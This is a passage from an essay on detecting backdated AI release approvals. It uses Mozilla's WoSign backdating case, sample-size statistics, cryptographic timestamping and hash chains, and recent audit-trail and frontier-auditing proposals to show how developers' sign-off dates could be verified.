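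An approval signed before the last test may have been an honest conditional approval, or the last test may have had nothing to do with the decision, for instance if staff were trying out a new testing method. To rule out these explanations, an investigator needs a list of the required tests, and any conditions, that the developer fixed before the results came in.

### How Mozilla caught WoSign

A case from web security shows that investigators can detect false dates without share-price data. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for websites by issuing digital certificates, which browsers check before treating a connection as secure. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned authorities from issuing certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing algorithm. Browsers came to reject SHA-1 certificates whose start date was on or after that day. But the authority chose the start date,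 so it could issue a certificate in 2016 and date it December 2015.

Mozilla's report *WoSign and StartCom*, which Markham (2016) announced on 26 September, concluded that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated about 60 certificates. As with a backdated approval, the motive was to get around a deadline, and any date before the deadline would have worked.

Nearly all the start dates on one type of WoSign SHA-1 certificate fell on Chinese working days, so staff evidently issued them by hand. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* counted 939 certificates of this type, of which 66 had a Sunday date. Four of those were dated on a Sunday that was officially a working day, and the other 62 on 20 December 2015, an ordinary Sunday. The start times of those 62 were spread over the full 24 hours, whereas the usual ones fell within office hours, with a gap for lunch.

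Customers who depended on SHA-1 had good reason to order certificates in December 2015, so an increase just before the ban would have been innocent. But that demand would not explain why employees had apparently worked around the clock on one Sunday.

Six of the certificates also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps, and apart from these six, none had a gap of more than 51 hours. Most gaps were under three hours.

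Three of the six timestamps were from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed, so the false date gave those certificates no advantage. This suggests the date came from a setting in WoSign's software. In July 2016, a security researcher had already obtained two certificates with the same December date.

At first, WoSign conceded only the researcher's two certificates and the six with outside timestamps, which it blamed on delays and a software bug. It insisted that the rest were genuine. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign later admitted to backdating 64 certificates.

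Mozilla found the same date at StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing the purchase. StartCom had issued a SHA-1 certificate to Tyro, an Australian payments company, with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The certificate first appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous one expired. Mozilla thought it more likely that StartCom had backdated the certificate than that Tyro had ordered it six months early from a company it had never used.

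Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor. WoSign's chief executive, who had approved the backdated certificates, lost his position, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would reject all certificates the two companies had issued under their existing roots.

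Mozilla could decide for itself which certificate authorities Firefox trusted, so it did not need to prove fraud in court. Most countries have no comparable gatekeeper for AI developers. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body settles disputes about safety commitments before a model's release.

### Why twenty approvals are too few

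Suppose researchers found a yes-or-no measure for approvals that worked like the sign of Heron and Lie's return differences. They could then use the same estimate of the manipulated share, $1-2q$, where $q$ is the share of negative results. For $n$ independent records, the standard error of this estimate is

$$SE = 2\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the approximation holds when $q$ is close to one half.

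| Records | Standard error (points) | Manipulated share two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 45% |
| 160 | 8 | 16% |
| 400 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 13,828 | 0.9 | 1.7% |

The last row is the number of unscheduled, at-the-money grants in Heron and Lie's sample from before the two-day rule. A developer that had falsified five of its 20 approvals would usually be indistinguishable from an honest one.

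Pooling approvals from several developers would help, but slowly. Sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). If each made ten comparable approvals a year, researchers would need two and a half years to collect 400, which would be barely enough to detect a manipulation rate of 10%, and they still could not tell which companies were responsible.

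A larger sample would also not correct a wrong baseline. The formula assumes that half of honest approvals give a negative result. If only 45% did, the formula would give a manipulation rate of 10% even when there was no manipulation. Heron and Lie could check their baseline by drawing random dates from the same company's share-price history, but approvals have no comparable history to draw from.

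A small sample is more useful for finding patterns that are rare in honest records. Suppose an approval precedes the last required test in 2% of honest cases, and one developer has four such approvals out of 20. If the cases are independent, the probability of four or more by chance is about 1 in 1,700. Searching sixteen developers raises the probability of finding at least one such record by chance to about 1 in 100. But if the honest rate is 10%, the probability for one developer is about 1 in 8, so the same record is very weak evidence.

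Pooling is therefore most useful for measuring how often honest records look odd. Mozilla could recognise a ten-day gap as extraordinary because it had hundreds of other WoSign certificates to compare it with. For a single developer, statistics can at most identify a few approvals worth examining, and investigators then need the documents to determine whether those approvals were backdated or pre-signed.

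### Lodging a fingerprint before the release

The two-day reporting rule did more to curb option backdating than any statistical test, because it required grants to be reported to an outsider soon after they were made. A similar rule could require AI developers to file each approval promptly with a regulator or another independent body.

But a deadline of two days after the approval would not be enough, because a developer could release a model on Monday, write the approval on Wednesday, date it Monday and still lodge it on time. The rule should require developers to lodge each approval before taking the step it permits. Somebody would also have to check for missing records, since companies that ignored the two-day rule kept manipulating grants at about the old rate.

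The rule would also have to specify whose signature counts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes do not clearly assign authority to make decisions. In those cases, it may be unclear which document is the approval.

The developer need not hand over the approval itself. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, used such fingerprints to date documents. The process now typically works like this:

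1. The developer computes the fingerprint of the signed approval.
2. It sends the fingerprint to a time-stamp authority, an outside service with its own clock.
3. The authority adds the time, signs the result and returns it.
4. An auditor who later receives the approval computes its fingerprint again and checks that it matches the one the authority signed.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams and colleagues, IETF RFC 3161), the internet standard for this exchange, describes the result as evidence that the data existed before a particular time and mentions critical deadlines as one use. According to its introduction, an organisation may also run its own time-stamping authority. That would be of little use here, because the developer would control the clock.

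An outside authority could also be dishonest. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link the fingerprints in a chain:

$$L_i = H(L_{i-1} \parallel x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the new fingerprint, $L_{i-1}$ is the previous link, $\parallel$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. Inserting a false record into last month's chain would change every later link. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the idea commercially since 1995 and printed its current fingerprint in the New York Times. To hide such a change, a forger would have had to alter copies of the newspaper that readers already owned.

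If a developer must submit every approval for timestamping before release, a backdated approval will have no timestamp from before the release. Without that requirement, a missing timestamp doesn't prove backdating, because an honest developer may not have requested one.

A developer could still cheat by lodging the fingerprints of two documents, one approving the release and one refusing it, and later producing only the one that looked better. To prevent this, the outside body could accept only one current decision per model and number any later amendments.

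### Proving that the signature came after the tests

A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. If an officer signs an approval on 4 March and the tests end on 8 March, a timestamp from 4 March will confirm that the approval existed well before the release. Somebody would have to compare it with the test records to see that the officer signed before the tests ended. If the developer waits until 9 March to request the timestamp, even that comparison will show nothing wrong.

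Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained that to establish the earliest time a document could have been finished, it has to include something nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of a kidnapping victim holding that day's newspaper works the same way. An approval could quote closing stock prices, the same data that exposed option backdating. If it correctly quotes the prices of 8 March, it cannot have been finished on 4 March.

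A closing price shows that a certain day has passed, but not that the tests are over. An outside evaluator could solve this by choosing a long random code and revealing it only when the last test ends. If the evaluator reveals the code at 18:00 on 8 March, the officer copies it into the approval, and the developer lodges the fingerprint at 11:00 on 9 March, the document must have been finished within those 17 hours.

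If the developer runs the tests itself, the approval could instead include the fingerprint of the complete results file. This is weaker because the developer could invent a results file in advance. In *Attestable Audits*, Beresford and colleagues (2025) propose running tests inside a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter. The hardware would certify the results and a public registry would publish them, while the model's weights and the test data would stay private. An approval could then cite the registry entry.

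Neither method shows when the officer decided. The officer could write the approval on 4 March, leave a space for the code and fill it in on 8 March without reading the results. Lodging the score limit before the tests would help. If a developer commits on 1 March to withhold any model that scores above 20 on a test of dangerous capability, an auditor can later see whether it released a model that scored 26 or quietly changed the limit.

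### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals would create parts of such a system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that records approvals and waivers alongside training runs, tests and deployments. Each approval lists the person responsible, the reasons, the model and the supporting test reports. A stricter version could require an approval to be logged before any deployment, so an auditor could check the order directly.

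Ojewale and colleagues also published working software that links the entries in a hash chain. The chain reveals a careless edit, but someone who controls the whole file could change an old entry and recompute every later link. To prevent that, the developer has to send the latest link regularly to an outsider, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping services, though they do not set a deadline for doing so.

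*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes attaching a bundle of evidence to each permission to deploy an AI system, with a fingerprint and a timestamp for every item. This would preserve the evidence the decision-makers had, which could help settle disputes like the one over the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report.

Other designs cover the actions of AI agents, but the same methods would work for approvals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes depositing fingerprints of important records outside the operator's control. *Mandato* (2026) would timestamp its log at regular intervals. It notes that EU law presumes data are intact if they have a timestamp from an officially qualified provider. A company that disputed such a record would therefore have to produce evidence against it.

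Auditors also have to compare the lodged fingerprints with the documents and the test records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the second level, auditors see decision records, samples of test logs and records of computing power, and can confirm that a developer followed its release procedure, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third level, they would review major decisions as they happen, which would make backdating much harder. Only the fourth level includes tamper-evident logs across all of a developer's infrastructure, and Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible in January 2026.

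By September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed that evaluators work inside companies, where they could cross-check evidence from different teams and systems. The agreements that METR and Apollo Research reached with developers that autumn could allow some of this cross-checking if the evaluators ask for the signed approvals.

### Costs and confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Timestamps are far cheaper, since a common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes regardless of the document's length, and requesting a timestamp takes seconds. A developer could therefore start timestamping fingerprints now and pay for a detailed audit only if a dispute arose.

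Developers may object that approvals contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A fingerprint does not reveal these. But if the approval is a standard form on which only the word "approved" or "refused" can vary, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of both versions and learn the decision from the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the document before fingerprinting it prevents this.

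Competitors could still infer from the timing of the fingerprints that a release is near. A developer could avoid this by lodging one combined fingerprint of the day's records every day, whether or not it had approved anything. But a combined fingerprint hides the number of documents, so a developer could again include both an approval and a refusal. It would be safer to lodge each decision separately with a regulator that keeps the register confidential.

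When a dispute requires the documents, auditors can read them on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Brundage and colleagues note that companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

A more serious objection is that permanent records may make people less candid. A safety officer who expects a regulator to read an approval may leave out doubts, or raise them only by phone. The objection has some force because lodging a fingerprint, although it does not require anyone to publish the document, makes the document harder to revise or deny later. Requiring fingerprints only for the final decision and the evidence it cites, and not for drafts, would reduce the problem.

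### Decisions that leave no false date

None of these methods would catch managers who privately agree to release a model whatever the tests show, then sign and file the approval on time. Only a witness, a message or a bad test result that the managers ignored could reveal that they had decided before seeing the results.

A true date also doesn't show how good the review was. An officer who spends two minutes on a 200-page report can produce the same timestamp as one who spends two days on it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

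A developer's approval of all its last 20 models is weak evidence of a rubber stamp. A reviewer who independently refuses one model in ten would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Staff may also fix or drop unsafe models before anyone requests a final approval, in which case a good safety process would produce very few refusals.
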